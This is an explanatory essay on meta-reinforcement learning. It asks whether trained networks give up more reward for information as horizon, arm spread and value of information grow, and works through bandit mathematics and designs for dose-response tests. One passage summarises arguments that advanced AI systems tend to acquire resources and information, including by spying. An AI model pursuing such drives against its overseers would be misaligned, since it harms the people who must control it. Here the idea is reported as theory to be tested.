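# Whether learned exploration cost scales with horizon length and information value

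## The question and the setting in which it is tested

An agent that learns by trial and error has to divide its choices between options it knows to be good and options it knows little about. Trying an unfamiliar option usually reduces reward now and may raise it later. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical rewards, taking the option that looks best is called exploitation, and trying something else and learning from the result is called exploration. Over the past decade, researchers have trained neural networks that explore new tasks without a programmed rule for exploring. It is less clear whether such a network gives up more reward for information when the information is more valuable.

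Suppose an agent has 5 pulls left on two slot machines. It knows that one machine pays 50 points every time. It has never tried the other, which has a one in ten chance of being a machine that always pays 60 points and otherwise always pays 40, for an average of 42. Trying it once therefore means an expected loss of 8 points. If it pays 60, the agent gains an extra 10 points on each of the 4 remaining pulls, so the expected gain is only 4 points and the agent should stay with the known machine. With 500 pulls left, the expected gain rises to 499 points while the expected loss is still 8, so the agent should try the other machine. The expected gain and loss are equal at 9 pulls.

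Problems of this kind are called bandits, after "one-armed bandit", an old nickname for the slot machine. In a bandit, an agent chooses repeatedly among options, or arms, whose average rewards it does not fully know at the start. The example has two arms. The horizon, also called the lifetime, episode length or block length, is the number of choices over which the agent can still use what it learns, here 5 or 500. Exploration cost is the expected immediate reward an agent gives up by taking an informative action instead of the one that looks best now, here 8 points. The value of information is the expected gain in later reward from choosing with the information rather than without it, which is 4 points at the short horizon and 499 at the long one. Bostrom (2012) notes in *The Superintelligent Will* that, under the standard formal definition, the value of information is never negative and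 is zero when the information would change no decision. If the untried machine could pay at most 49 points, finding out its exact payout would be worth nothing, even with 500 pulls left.

Arm spread and reward noise also matter. Arm spread is how widely the arms' true average rewards vary across the tasks an agent may meet. For the untried machine it is 6 points, measured as a standard deviation. If the two possible averages were 38 and 78 points, still at nine to one, the overall average would stay at 42 but the spread would double to 12. Trying the machine would then be worth 11.2 points to the agent with 5 pulls left, more than the unchanged exploration cost of 8, so the agent should try it even at the short horizon. Reward noise is how much the reward of a single arm varies from one pull to the next. The machines above have none, so one pull reveals a machine's average. If payouts varied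 around that average with a standard deviation of 30 points, a single payout of 55 would hardly distinguish a 40-point machine from a 60-point one. Even the average of nine pulls would typically be off by about 10 points, and the agent would incur the exploration cost on all nine.

Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, built a bandit in which they could set spread and noise separately. One arm always pays 0. The other arm's average reward varies from task to task around a mean of −1, so a first pull loses 1 point on average and is worthwhile only if enough pulls remain and the arm has a fair chance of averaging above 0.

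### How a network learns to explore

Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) means training one network on many related tasks so that it learns, within each new task, from its own actions and rewards without further changes to its weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as two nested loops. The inner loop is the learning that goes on within a task. The outer loop adjusts the weights across tasks. In the version that most of the bandit experiments use, known as RL², the procedure runs like this:

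1. The training program samples a task from a fixed distribution. For a bandit, it draws an average reward for each arm. It also clears the network's memory.
2. At every step the network receives its previous action and the reward that followed, updates its memory, and produces a probability for each possible next action.
3. The network acts, collects a reward and repeats step 2 until the task's choices run out. Its memory carries over from each step to the next.
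4. The outer loop, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, changes the weights so that total reward over a whole task goes up on average. Then the program samples new tasks.
5. After many thousands of tasks, the researchers freeze the weights and give the network tasks it has not met before.

For a bandit with *T* pulls, the quantity that the outer loop tries to maximize is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{M\sim p(M)}\left[\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\right]\right]$$

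where θ stands for the weights, *M* for a task from the distribution *p(M)*, and *r*<sub>t</sub> for the reward at step *t*. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.8 a reward ten pulls away counts for about a tenth of a reward now, so heavy discounting shortens the horizon that matters in training, whatever the length of the task.

No term in this sum rewards information. The need to explore is implicit, as the survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, because a network that finds out early what kind of task it is in collects more reward in the rest of it. According to *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a network trained to the optimum mimics the Bayes-optimal policy. An agent with that policy knows the distribution of tasks, updates correctly on evidence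 and maximizes expected total reward, so it explores exactly as much as is worthwhile. But training often stops short of the optimum, and theory does not predict what the network does then.

The best-known early example is *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues at DeepMind, 2016), which trained a small recurrent network on two-armed bandits. A recurrent network's memory is a pattern of activity that it passes forward from step to step. Each arm gave a reward of 1 with some probability and 0 otherwise. The two probabilities were drawn anew for each task, uniformly between 0 and 1, which gives an arm spread of about 0.29 and reward noise of up to 0.5. Each task lasted 100 pulls. After training the network on 20,000 tasks, the researchers set the learning rate to zero and tested it on 300 new ones.

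The frozen network still learned within each task. Compared with always pulling the better arm, it lost less reward than two standard hand-written methods, Thompson sampling and UCB. Thompson sampling draws a guess about each arm from current beliefs and picks the arm with the best draw, while UCB favors arms it has tried less often. The Gittins index, a calculated strategy that served as the optimal benchmark, did somewhat better than the network. When Wang and colleagues withheld the reward input, performance fell to chance, which confirms that the network was learning from its rewards. The published curves average the best 5 of 100 training configurations, so they show what the method can achieve more than its typical performance.

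The memory need not be recurrent. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2025) used a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, whose input includes a record of its recent actions and rewards. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a language model that gets up to three attempts at the same puzzle or shopping task and writes a reflection between attempts. The outer loop credits an action in the first attempt with part of the reward from later ones, so a failed attempt that turns up something useful can still earn reward.

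These papers use "trial" and "episode" differently, which easily misleads readers. Wang and colleagues call a single pull a trial and the whole task an episode, whereas Beck and colleagues call the whole task a trial and divide it into episodes.

### A means to reward or a leftover routine

A trained network that gives up reward on its first pulls may be exploring as a means to later reward. In that case, its choices depend on how much the information would add to later reward in the current task, and it would give up less reward if the information were worth less. Alternatively, it may be running a fixed exploratory routine, such as trying each arm three times and then settling on one, that the outer loop found because it raised reward on the training tasks. Reward maximization produced the behavior in either case, but a network running a fixed routine would, once frozen, explore the same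 way whatever the information is worth.

If every training task has the same horizon and the same arm spread, a well-tuned routine can earn as much as weighing cost against benefit, so the outer loop gets no signal favoring either. Lange and Sprekeler showed that meta-RL sometimes produces behavior that ignores evidence altogether. Under some settings of spread and noise, their trained networks always chose the sure arm, even in tasks where the other arm was better, and this was the optimal policy in those settings.

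Rentschler and Roberts define exploration as choosing actions "with the aim of acquiring information", which assumes an answer to the question in dispute. Yet when they trained their transformer on bandits with no weight on later episodes, it still explored, with no appreciable loss of performance. (In a small maze, giving weight to later reward did help.) The bandit result suggests that training can produce behavior with later benefits without rewarding those benefits. Rentschler and Roberts propose that the network's outputs vary somewhat like random draws from its beliefs, which would make it behave much like Thompson sampling. If so, its exploration fades as the agent becomes more certain but does not depend on how many choices are left.

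Another experiment by Wang and colleagues gives some reason to expect more than a fixed routine. The arms' payout probabilities shifted during each task, quickly in some tasks and slowly in others. The network adjusted to new results faster in the quickly changing tasks, although it could tell which kind it was in only from its own rewards. This is a graded response to conditions, but it concerns how fast the network learns, not how much reward it will give up to learn.

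The distinction bears on a broader claim about advanced AI. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will tend to improve themselves and acquire resources unless their designers counteract it. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) extends the argument to information, describing an "exploration drive" to search for resources and a motive to acquire information by trading, by spying or through better sensors. Bostrom's more general instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom expects agents to value many kinds of information for this reason, but adds that an agent may prefer less knowledge when acquiring it takes time and effort, and has no general reason to seek knowledge it cannot use. The thesis therefore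 treats information as a means, and implies that agents will seek more of it when it is more useful or easier to get. A network with a fixed routine might explore just as much in the tasks it was trained on, but it would be poor evidence for the thesis, since its exploration would not depend on the usefulness of what it finds. Even a perfectly graded response would support only one step of the argument, because these experiments keep a single goal, reward, and do not compare agents that want different things. A single instance of costly exploration cannot distinguish a fixed routine from a graded response, since both predict it.

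The clearest early example comes from Wang and colleagues, who trained a network on bandit tasks with eleven arms and five pulls. Nine arms gave a reward of 1, and one target arm, which changed from task to task, gave 5. The eleventh arm gave between 0.1 and 1, and the exact amount revealed which arm was the target. On the first pull, the informative arm was worth 0.55 on average and any other arm was worth 1.4, so choosing the informative arm gave up 0.85 in expected reward. The trained network chose it anyway, then pulled the target for the rest of the task. This strategy earns 20.55 per task on average, compared with 11 for an agent that searches the other arms one by one. But the informative arm, the number of pulls and the target's reward were the same in every task, so a fixed rule of pulling arm eleven first describes the network's behavior as well as any weighing of lost reward against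 the benefit of information.

Distinguishing the two readings requires a dose-response test, which varies the value of information or the reward given up to get it in steps and checks whether exploration cost follows. The steps must be chosen carefully. In the eleven-arm task, shortening the horizon from five pulls to two would not distinguish the readings, because the informative arm is still the best first choice with two pulls left (5.55 in total, against 3.2 for searching). If the target's payout is also lowered from 5 to 1.5, an optimal agent skips the informative arm with two pulls left but takes it with three, while a network that has only learned to start with arm eleven takes it both times.

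## How much an optimal agent would pay for information

A Bayes-optimal agent works out its first choice by reasoning backward from its last. With *r* pulls left, it rates each arm by the reward it expects from that arm now, plus the reward it expects from the remaining *r* − 1 pulls after learning from the result:

$$V_r(b)=\max_a\ \mathbb{E}\left[\,x_a+V_{r-1}(b'_a)\ \middle|\ b\,\right],\qquad V_0=0$$

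Here *b* is the agent's beliefs about the arms, *x*<sub>a</sub> is the reward from arm *a*, and *b*′<sub>a</sub> is the agent's beliefs after seeing that reward. Information matters only through the second term, which is zero when one pull is left. *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* notes that exact solutions exist for only a few kinds of bandit, because the calculation has to cover every history of actions and rewards the agent might encounter. Two of the simplest bandits show how much immediate reward is worth giving up for information, and how that amount depends on horizon, arm spread and noise.

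### The break-even price of an unknown arm

Suppose each pull of one arm gives a reward of either 1 or 0, and the agent considers every success rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. The expected reward from a first pull is 0.5. The other arm gives a known average reward of λ per pull. If λ is above 0.5, the agent gives up λ − 0.5 in expected immediate reward by trying the unknown arm. The break-even value is the λ at which the two arms are equally good as a first choice.

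With one pull left, information is useless and the break-even value is 0.5. With more pulls left, the agent needs to know how a result would change its estimate. If every success rate is equally likely at the start, one success raises the expected success rate to 2/3 and one failure lowers it to 1/3. A second success in a row raises it to 3/4.

Once an optimal agent prefers the known arm, it never goes back to the unknown one. Pulling the known arm teaches it nothing, so its beliefs stay the same while the time left to use any discovery shrinks. *Structural Properties of Bayesian Bandits with Exponential Family Distributions* (2011) states this rule for a broad class of schemes for weighting later pulls. Because the agent never switches back, choosing the known arm first is worth exactly *r*λ.

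With two pulls left, the agent that tries the unknown arm gets 0.5 on average. Half the time it sees a success and pulls again for an expected 2/3. Otherwise it switches to the known arm and gets λ. Setting the two plans equal gives

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23+\tfrac12\lambda=2\lambda\quad\Rightarrow\quad\lambda=\tfrac59\approx0.556$$

At that point the agent gives up 1/18 of a point on the first pull. It has a one in two chance of finding an arm that is better by 1/9, so its expected gain is also 1/18.

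With three pulls left, a first success justifies a second try, and a second success justifies a third. Any failure sends the agent to the known arm for good:

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\left(\tfrac23+\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac34+\tfrac13\lambda\right)+\tfrac12\cdot2\lambda=3\lambda\quad\Rightarrow\quad\lambda=\tfrac{13}{22}\approx0.591$$

The same reasoning gives 77/125, or 0.616, with four pulls left and 89/140, or about 0.636, with five. As the number of pulls increases from one to five, the most an optimal agent would give up on its first pull rises from 0 to 0.056, 0.091, 0.116 and 0.136, with each additional pull adding less than the one before. If the known arm yields 0.58, the agent should start with it when two pulls remain and with the unknown arm when three remain.

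Lattimore (2015), in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*, recounts a proof by Bradt, Johnson and Karlin (1956) in *On Sequential Designs for Maximizing the Sum of n Observations*. They showed that when an agent chooses between an unknown arm and one with a known payoff, the best strategy is to compute a single number, called an index, for the unknown arm and keep pulling that arm as long as its index exceeds the known payoff. The index depends only on the agent's current beliefs about the unknown arm and the number of pulls left. The break-even values above are this index for an agent that has not yet seen a result.

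Because the index falls as pulls run out, the agent needs better results to stay on the unknown arm as the task goes on. *Structural Properties* shows that when the two arms start out equally good, the lowest first result that keeps the agent on the unknown arm is never below that arm's prior average. A result equal to the average usually makes the agent switch, because its estimate of the arm is unchanged and it has one fewer pull in which to benefit from more information. An optimal agent therefore sacrifices immediate reward for information mostly early in the task.

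The better-known Gittins index extends the idea to endless tasks with a discount factor γ below 1. John Gittins showed that in such tasks, an agent facing any number of unknown arms can rate each arm separately and pull the one with the highest index. *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit* (2026) describes the index as the highest price worth paying for the chance to keep playing an arm. *Gittens Index* (2019), a short explainer, reprints some of the values Gittins published in 1979 for γ = 0.75, including 0.621 for an arm whose possible success rates are all equally likely. At that discount factor, all present and future pulls together count as much as four undiscounted pulls, and the break-even value with four pulls left is nearly the same, 0.616.

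Gittins's theorem fails in most bandit experiments, because they have a fixed number of pulls and more than one unknown arm. *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation* (2016) defines a version of the index for a fixed horizon, but Lattimore gives examples where following it is not optimal. It is still a good approximation with two unknown arms, according to Lattimore's proofs and simulations. Researchers who want the exact optimum as a benchmark must run the full backward calculation or choose a task with a single unknown arm.

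### Test pulls in the Gaussian bandit

In the bandit of Lange and Sprekeler, which sets a sure 0 against one uncertain arm, the uncertain arm's average reward comes from a normal distribution with mean −1. The standard deviation of that distribution is the arm spread, σ<sub>p</sub>, and the standard deviation of single rewards around the average is the reward noise, σ<sub>l</sub>. Lange and Sprekeler consider an agent that pulls the uncertain arm *n* times as a test, then picks whichever arm looks better and stays with it for the rest of the *T* pulls. Its expected total reward is

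$$R(n)=-n+(T-n)\left[s\,\varphi\!\left(\frac1s\right)-\Phi\!\left(-\frac1s\right)\right],\qquad s^2=\frac{n\,\sigma_p^4}{n\,\sigma_p^2+\sigma_l^2}$$

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a point and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of it.

The term −*n* is the exploration cost, since each test pull earns 1 point less on average than the sure arm. *T* − *n* is the number of pulls on which the agent can use what it learned. The quantity *s* measures how far the test typically moves the agent's estimate of the arm. It is 0 without a test and approaches σ<sub>p</sub> as the test gets longer, more slowly when rewards are noisy.

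The bracket is the expected reward on each pull after the test. Across many tasks, the agent's estimates follow a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation *s*. The agent pulls the uncertain arm only if its estimate is above 0 and otherwise takes the sure 0, so the bracket is the average estimate with negative estimates counted as 0. Φ(−1/*s*) is the chance that the estimate is above 0. Powell and Ryzhov (2018) derive the same expression for the value of *n* observations of one option in their textbook *Optimal Learning*.

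With *T* = 100 and σ<sub>p</sub> = σ<sub>l</sub> = 1, *s* is 0.82 after two test pulls, and the estimate is positive in 11% of tasks. The bracket is 0.0435 points per pull, or 4.27 points over the remaining 98 pulls. Subtracting the 2 points lost to testing leaves a net gain of 2.27. The net gain is 1.49 with one test pull and 2.17 with three, so two is the best number.

The table gives the best test for several horizons and arm spreads, with reward noise fixed at 1. The last column gives a break-even loss like the one for the success-or-failure arm. This is the largest average loss per test pull at which some test still breaks even, found by varying the arm's mean instead of fixing it at −1.

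| Horizon *T* | Arm spread σ<sub>p</sub> | Best number of test pulls | Expected total reward | Break-even loss per test pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 1 | 2 | 2.3 | 1.22 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 61.6 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 3 | 2 | 69.8 | 4.90 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 344.5 | 17.1 |

These figures assume that the agent fixes the length of its test in advance. A fully optimal agent decides again after every pull, so it does at least as well and may start exploring at shorter horizons. The optima that Lange and Sprekeler plot and compare with their trained networks may also differ a little from the table. Their appendix uses the uncertainty that remains after the test, but the calculation needs the noise in the estimate for a given true average, which is smaller.

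### When paying nothing is right

With 20 pulls and a spread and noise of 1, a single test pull loses 1 point and adds 0.48 points of later reward. Longer fixed tests do worse, so the best fixed test has length zero. A fixed test first produces a net gain at a horizon of 41 pulls. An agent that can react to results should test at shorter horizons. With 25 pulls, it gains on net by making one test pull, then two to four more if the estimate is close to 0. No plan produces a net gain with 13 pulls or fewer. Even if one pull revealed the arm's true average exactly, knowing it would add only 0.083 points to each of the remaining 12 pulls, for a total just under the 1 point lost.

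An optimal agent would therefore never explore in an experiment that varied the horizon from 2 to 13 pulls in this bandit. It would appear insensitive to the horizon, just like an agent that had never learned to explore.

At a spread of 0.5, the threshold for a fixed test is far higher, at roughly 7,800 pulls. At that threshold, the best test length jumps from zero to 12 pulls, because the first few observations add almost nothing by themselves. One test pull raises expected reward by about 0.0000002 points per later pull, since a single noisy reward hardly ever moves the estimate from −1 to above 0. Twelve test pulls raise it by 0.0015 points, several thousand times as much.

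Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that, under broad conditions, a very small amount of information has a marginal value of zero, as summarized in *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2000). Useful information must therefore bring increasing returns over some range. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) explains why. When an agent has a limited set of actions, each action is best over a range of beliefs. Information too weak to move the agent out of its current range doesn't change its decision, so it has no value. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (De Lara and Gossner, 2019) shows that information has positive value if and only if it has some chance of making one of the currently best actions no longer best.

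The result depends on how one measures information, as Radner and Stiglitz noted. Whitmeyer proves that under one natural measure, information never has increasing returns, provided the agent can choose the most useful signal of each size. For example, a signal that reveals the arm's true average one time in a hundred, and otherwise reveals nothing, is worth a hundredth of full information. A bandit agent can't get such a signal and has to learn from noisy pulls, whose value often follows the pattern that Radner and Stiglitz described.

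Powell and Ryzhov show that whether returns diminish from the first observation depends on how noisy the observations are. In their example, an option looks 5 points worse than the best alternative, and the agent's uncertainty about it has a standard deviation of 1.5. With noise of 1, each observation adds less value than the one before. With noise of 2.5, the first few observations add very little, later ones add more, and returns diminish only after that.

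Increasing returns also affect how an optimal agent spreads its tests over many arms. *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information* finds that when many arms are identical, it is often better to ignore some than to test all of them equally. Powell and Ryzhov give an example with 50 tests and up to 50 arms. With little noise, the agent should test each arm once, but at the highest noise level they consider, the agent should pick eight arms arbitrarily and test only those. Leaving most arms untried can therefore be optimal, so it does not by itself show that an agent undervalues information.

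### Longer horizons buy more information, but not in proportion

The value of information grows almost in proportion to the horizon, because the agent uses it on every later pull. When the spread and noise are both 1, a single test pull is worth 0.48 points in a task of 20 pulls, 2.5 in a task of 100 and 25 in a task of 1,000. The optimal number of test pulls grows much more slowly, because each one improves the estimate less than the last. It rises from 2 in a task of 100 pulls to 10 in a task of 1,000 and about 32 in a task of 10,000, so testing falls from 2% of the task to 1% and then to 0.3%.

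Feit and Berman (2018), in *Test & Roll*, reach a similar conclusion about marketing experiments. A company shows each of two versions of an advertisement or web page to *n* customers, then shows the more profitable one to all the others. Assuming normally distributed responses and the same prior beliefs about both versions, they derive the most profitable *n* exactly. In the notation of the Gaussian bandit it is

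$$n^*=\sqrt{\frac{T}{4}k+\left(\frac34k\right)^2}-\frac34k,\qquad k=\left(\frac{\sigma_l}{\sigma_p}\right)^2$$

Setting the derivative of the expected profit to zero confirms the formula. When the spread equals the noise, the formula gives a test size of 4.3 customers per version for a horizon of 100 customers and 15.1 for a horizon of 1,000, so a horizon ten times longer makes the test 3.5 times larger. The test size never exceeds √*T* · σ<sub>l</sub>/(2σ<sub>p</sub>), and over long horizons it grows with the square root of the number of customers.

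Under this formula, *n*\* is above zero at every horizon, however short, because both versions start out equally promising and the company expects to lose nothing by showing either one to the next customer. Exploration cost therefore starts at zero, as it does in any bandit whose arms all come from the same distribution. In such a task, an agent that tries both arms early on has not yet shown that it would give up expected reward for information.

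The price an agent should accept per pull grows more slowly still. In the table, the break-even loss rises from 1.22 at 100 pulls to 1.82 at 1,000, about half as much again for ten times the horizon. Lattimore proves that the fixed-horizon index of an arm with normally distributed rewards and noise of 1 exceeds the arm's expected reward by at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\log\frac{m}{(\log m)^{3/2}}}$$

for all but the shortest horizons, where *m* is the number of pulls left and σ is the standard deviation of the agent's beliefs about the arm's average. This ceiling is 2.2σ with 100 pulls left and 3.4σ with 10,000. For very long horizons the true value has the same shape, so the premium ends up growing with the square root of a logarithm.

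Even a perfect agent should change its behavior only modestly when the horizon doubles, so a less than proportional response from a trained agent is not evidence of a flaw. Horizons spaced by factors of ten are much more likely to reveal an effect than evenly spaced ones.

Small departures from the optimum also reduce reward only slightly when the horizon is long. At 1,000 pulls, an agent that makes 5 test pulls instead of 10 earns 6% less, and one that makes 20 earns 9% less. Training by reward therefore puts only weak pressure on a network to find the exact number, so we can reasonably expect only a rough match to the theoretical curve.

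### Wider spread raises the value but can shorten the test

The last three rows of the table and the row for *T* = 100 with a spread of 1 have the same horizon but different arm spreads. As the spread rises from 0.5 to 1, 3 and 10, expected reward rises from 0 to 344.5 points. The best numbers of test pulls for those four spreads are 0, 2, 2 and 1.

A wider spread raises the value of finding out how good an arm is, as in the slot-machine example, but it also makes the arm's quality easier to see. When averages differ by 10 points from task to task and single rewards vary by only 1, one pull is enough to judge the arm. Feit and Berman's formula, where the arms start level, shows only the second effect. With 100 customers and noise of 1, the best test shrinks from 7.4 customers per version to 4.3, 1.6 and 0.5 as the spread widens over the same range.

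So an agent that makes fewer exploratory pulls when the arms differ more may be responding correctly. The break-even loss, which is the most the agent will accept losing for a pull, is a more reliable measure than the number of pulls. In the table it rises throughout, from 0.44 to 17.1, even at the step where the number of test pulls falls. Russo (2019), in *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices*, shows that with normally distributed rewards, as γ approaches 1 and the agent becomes very patient, an arm's Gittins index approaches the level that the arm's true average has only a 1 − γ chance of exceeding. Greater uncertainty raises that level, and therefore the loss the agent will accept, even if the expected reward stays the same.

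Reward noise has a similarly mixed effect. With 1,000 pulls in total and a spread of 1, raising the noise from 1 to 2 lengthens the best test from 10 pulls to 17, because the agent needs more observations to learn as much. With 100 pulls in total, the same change shortens it from 2 pulls to 0, because the agent can no longer learn enough in time for the test to be worthwhile.

"The options differ more" can also mean that the agent already expects one of them to be better, and a larger expected gap makes information less valuable. De Lara and Gossner show that information is worth most to an agent that is undecided between its best actions, since even a weak signal can then settle the choice. If the uncertain arm in the Gaussian bandit averaged 0 across tasks instead of −1, one test pull would be worth 0.28 points per later pull, eleven times as much as before, and the pull itself would not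 lower expected reward. An experiment on arm spread therefore has to hold the expected gap between the arms constant.

### What higher stakes have to mean

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which test is best. If all rewards in the Gaussian bandit are ten times as large, each test pull loses 10 points on average instead of 1, the spread and noise are also ten times as large, and the expected total for every possible test is ten times what it was. Feit and Berman's formula contains the spread and noise only as a ratio, so scaling both equally doesn't change its result. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the best test either when the number of pulls is fixed, because the agent collects the constant whatever it does.

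Making every prize ten times larger does not change the value of information relative to the reward an agent gives up to get it, so an optimal agent should behave the same way. This makes the experiment a useful control. A trained network might still change its behavior because rewards far outside its training range are unfamiliar inputs, and that change would not be evidence that it weighs the value of information against the reward it gives up.

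For higher stakes to justify more exploration, later payoffs have to rise relative to what the information costs now. The success-or-failure arm with two pulls left shows by how much. If rewards on the second pull count *w* times as much as rewards on the first, the break-even value becomes

$$\lambda=\frac{3+2w}{6+3w}$$

The known arm's break-even payoff is 5/9 at *w* = 1, as before, 0.583 at *w* = 2, and 0.639 at *w* = 10. It never exceeds 2/3, however large the second payoff, because a single success raises the agent's estimate of the unknown arm only to 2/3. If the known arm's payoff is above 2/3, one pull of the unknown arm cannot change the agent's next choice, so increasing the later payoff cannot make that pull worthwhile.

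## Which kinds of agent the test can tell apart

An optimal agent gives up more immediate reward for information when more choices remain or the arms differ more, but some much simpler rules produce part of the same pattern. A dose-response test therefore has to include conditions where those rules and the optimal agent behave differently.

Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, sort exploration methods by the information that guides exploratory actions. Their categories range from blind methods, which act without regard to reward, to deliberate methods, which aim for the best possible balance between exploring and exploiting. They file meta-learning under deliberate exploration, next to Bayes-optimal planning. A particular trained network may not belong there, since training could also have produced something cruder. Besides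 the Bayes-optimal agent and Thompson sampling, four rules matter here:

- An upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule adds a bonus to each arm's estimated average and picks the highest total. In the version considered here, the bonus is proportional to the agent's uncertainty about the arm.
- A novelty bonus is a fixed bonus for choosing something unfamiliar. Dubois, Habicht and colleagues (2021), in *Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics*, treat it as a cheap version of UCB, since the agent only needs to know whether it has seen an option before.
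- Constant random noise makes the agent pick an arm at random on a fixed share of its choices.
- A "test first, then act" schedule makes a set number of test pulls and then stays with the arm that looks best. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) uses a similar scheme for language-model agents, which get up to 100 steps to explore an environment before any task begins.

Suppose each agent starts with correct beliefs about the arm spread, and its first choice is between a known arm and an uncertain arm with a lower expected reward. The table shows how each agent's willingness to try the uncertain arm changes when one condition varies and the others stay the same.

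| Agent | More choices left | Wider arm spread | Higher price of information | Information becomes unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | Accepts a larger loss | Accepts a larger loss | Stops above the break-even price | Stops |
| Thompson sampling | No change | Explores more often | Explores less often | No change |
| UCB rule | No change | Accepts a larger loss | Stops once the loss exceeds the bonus | No change |
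| Novelty bonus | No change | No change | Stops once the loss exceeds the bonus | No change |
| Constant random noise | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Test first, then act | No change | No change | No change | No change |

Only the horizon and usability columns separate the Bayes-optimal agent from all the others. The last two rows are identical, but a noisy agent spreads its exploratory pulls over the whole task, while an agent following a schedule makes them at the start. Noise also makes an agent's choices inconsistent, so Dubois and colleagues showed people every set of options twice. They also included an obviously poor option that almost no one would choose except at random.

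Some versions of these rules behave differently. The standard UCB formula in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) bases its bonus on how many rounds have passed and how often the agent has tried the arm, so the bonus does not depend on arm spread. *Ballad* (2026), a method for choosing among language models, uses the total horizon in place of the rounds passed. Its bonus is 41% larger in a task of 10,000 choices than in one of 100, so an agent using it would show a horizon effect. But for an arm with a given number of pulls, the bonus is as large on the last choice, when information is no longer useful, as on the first.

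Random exploration can also vary. A softmax rule picks a much worse arm less often than a slightly worse one, so its exploration depends on how much reward it would give up. *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) reports that random exploration in people increases when exploring is more valuable.

### Why an arm-spread test is not enough

In the bandit of Lange and Sprekeler, Thompson sampling draws a guess at the uncertain arm's mean from a normal distribution centered on −1, and pulls that arm if the guess is above the other arm's certain reward of 0. It starts with the uncertain arm in 2% of tasks when the distribution's spread is 0.5, 16% when it is 1, 37% when it is 3 and 46% when it is 10. Centering the distribution on −2 instead of −1, at a spread of 1, lowers the share from 16% to 2%. An experimenter who varied only the spread and the center would see exploration rise with the value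 of information and fall with the expected loss from exploring.

These percentages are the same with 1,000 pulls left as with one. Thompson sampling favors uncertain arms because they have a better chance of being the best arm, and that chance does not depend on how long the agent can use the discovery. As Min, Maglaras and Moallemi (2019) note in *Thompson Sampling with Information Relaxation Penalties*, it still explores on the last choice, when an optimal agent would take the arm that looks best. At a spread of 3, it loses an average of 0.37 points by doing so. An arm-spread test alone therefore cannot establish that an agent seeks information for its later use. Thompson sampling is a realistic alternative explanation for trained networks, since Rentschler and Roberts suspected that their transformer was doing something close to it.

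Min and colleagues' variant of Thompson sampling responds to the horizon. Instead of guessing an arm's true average, it guesses what the agent's estimate would be after n − 1 more rewards, where n is the number of choices left. With a spread and noise of 1, this variant starts with the uncertain arm 0% of the time with one pull left, 8% with two, 14% with six and 15.7% with 100. Ordinary Thompson sampling does so 15.9% of the time, so the variant's rate can barely rise at longer horizons. By contrast, the break-even loss for the best fixed test rises by about half between 100 and 1,000 pulls. An experiment that compares only one pull with six could not distinguish this variant from an optimal agent, so it needs some long horizons as well.

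An informative option that can never be the best one also helps identify Thompson sampling, which never picks it. In an example from *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, one of several numbered arms always pays 1 and the others pay nothing. An extra "revealing" action pays one half divided by the number of the winning arm, which identifies that arm at once. Thompson sampling ignores this action because it never pays more than 0.5, and a UCB rule would pass over it for the same reason. With ten ordinary arms, they do so even though the revealing action pays more on the first pull, averaging 0.15 against 0.10 for any other arm. The informative arm in the eleven-arm task of Wang and colleagues could never be the best either, so Thompson sampling can't explain why their network chose it, although a fixed routine still can.

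### Three levels of test

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy, or rule for choosing, if their actions influenced the world in a different way. In its simplest example, a mouse can go left or right, and the cheese is on the right nine times in ten. If someone changes the odds so that the cheese is usually on the left, and the mouse has a chance to find out, it will change direction. A thermostat fails this test because it would go on as before if an engineer rewired the heater to cool the room. However, its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the paper counts the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. It treats most reinforcement learning the same way, because the training process adapts to a changed environment but the frozen policy generally does not.

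In a dose-response test, it therefore matters whether the training process or the trained network adapts. Researchers can train a separate network at each dose, for instance one on tasks of 100 pulls and another on tasks of 1,000. If the networks trained on longer tasks explore more, training has selected exploration according to its usefulness. But each network may still run a fixed routine, such as two test pulls in one case and ten in the other, in which case only the training process has responded to the dose.

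A more demanding test trains one network on a mixture of doses and gives it the current dose as an input. For the horizon, this input is a horizon cue, which gives the number of choices left. Since the weights are the same at every dose, a different first choice must come from the network's use of the cue. Such a network may be an exception to what Kenton and colleagues say about frozen policies, because its behavior can still change with what it learns about the consequences of its actions.

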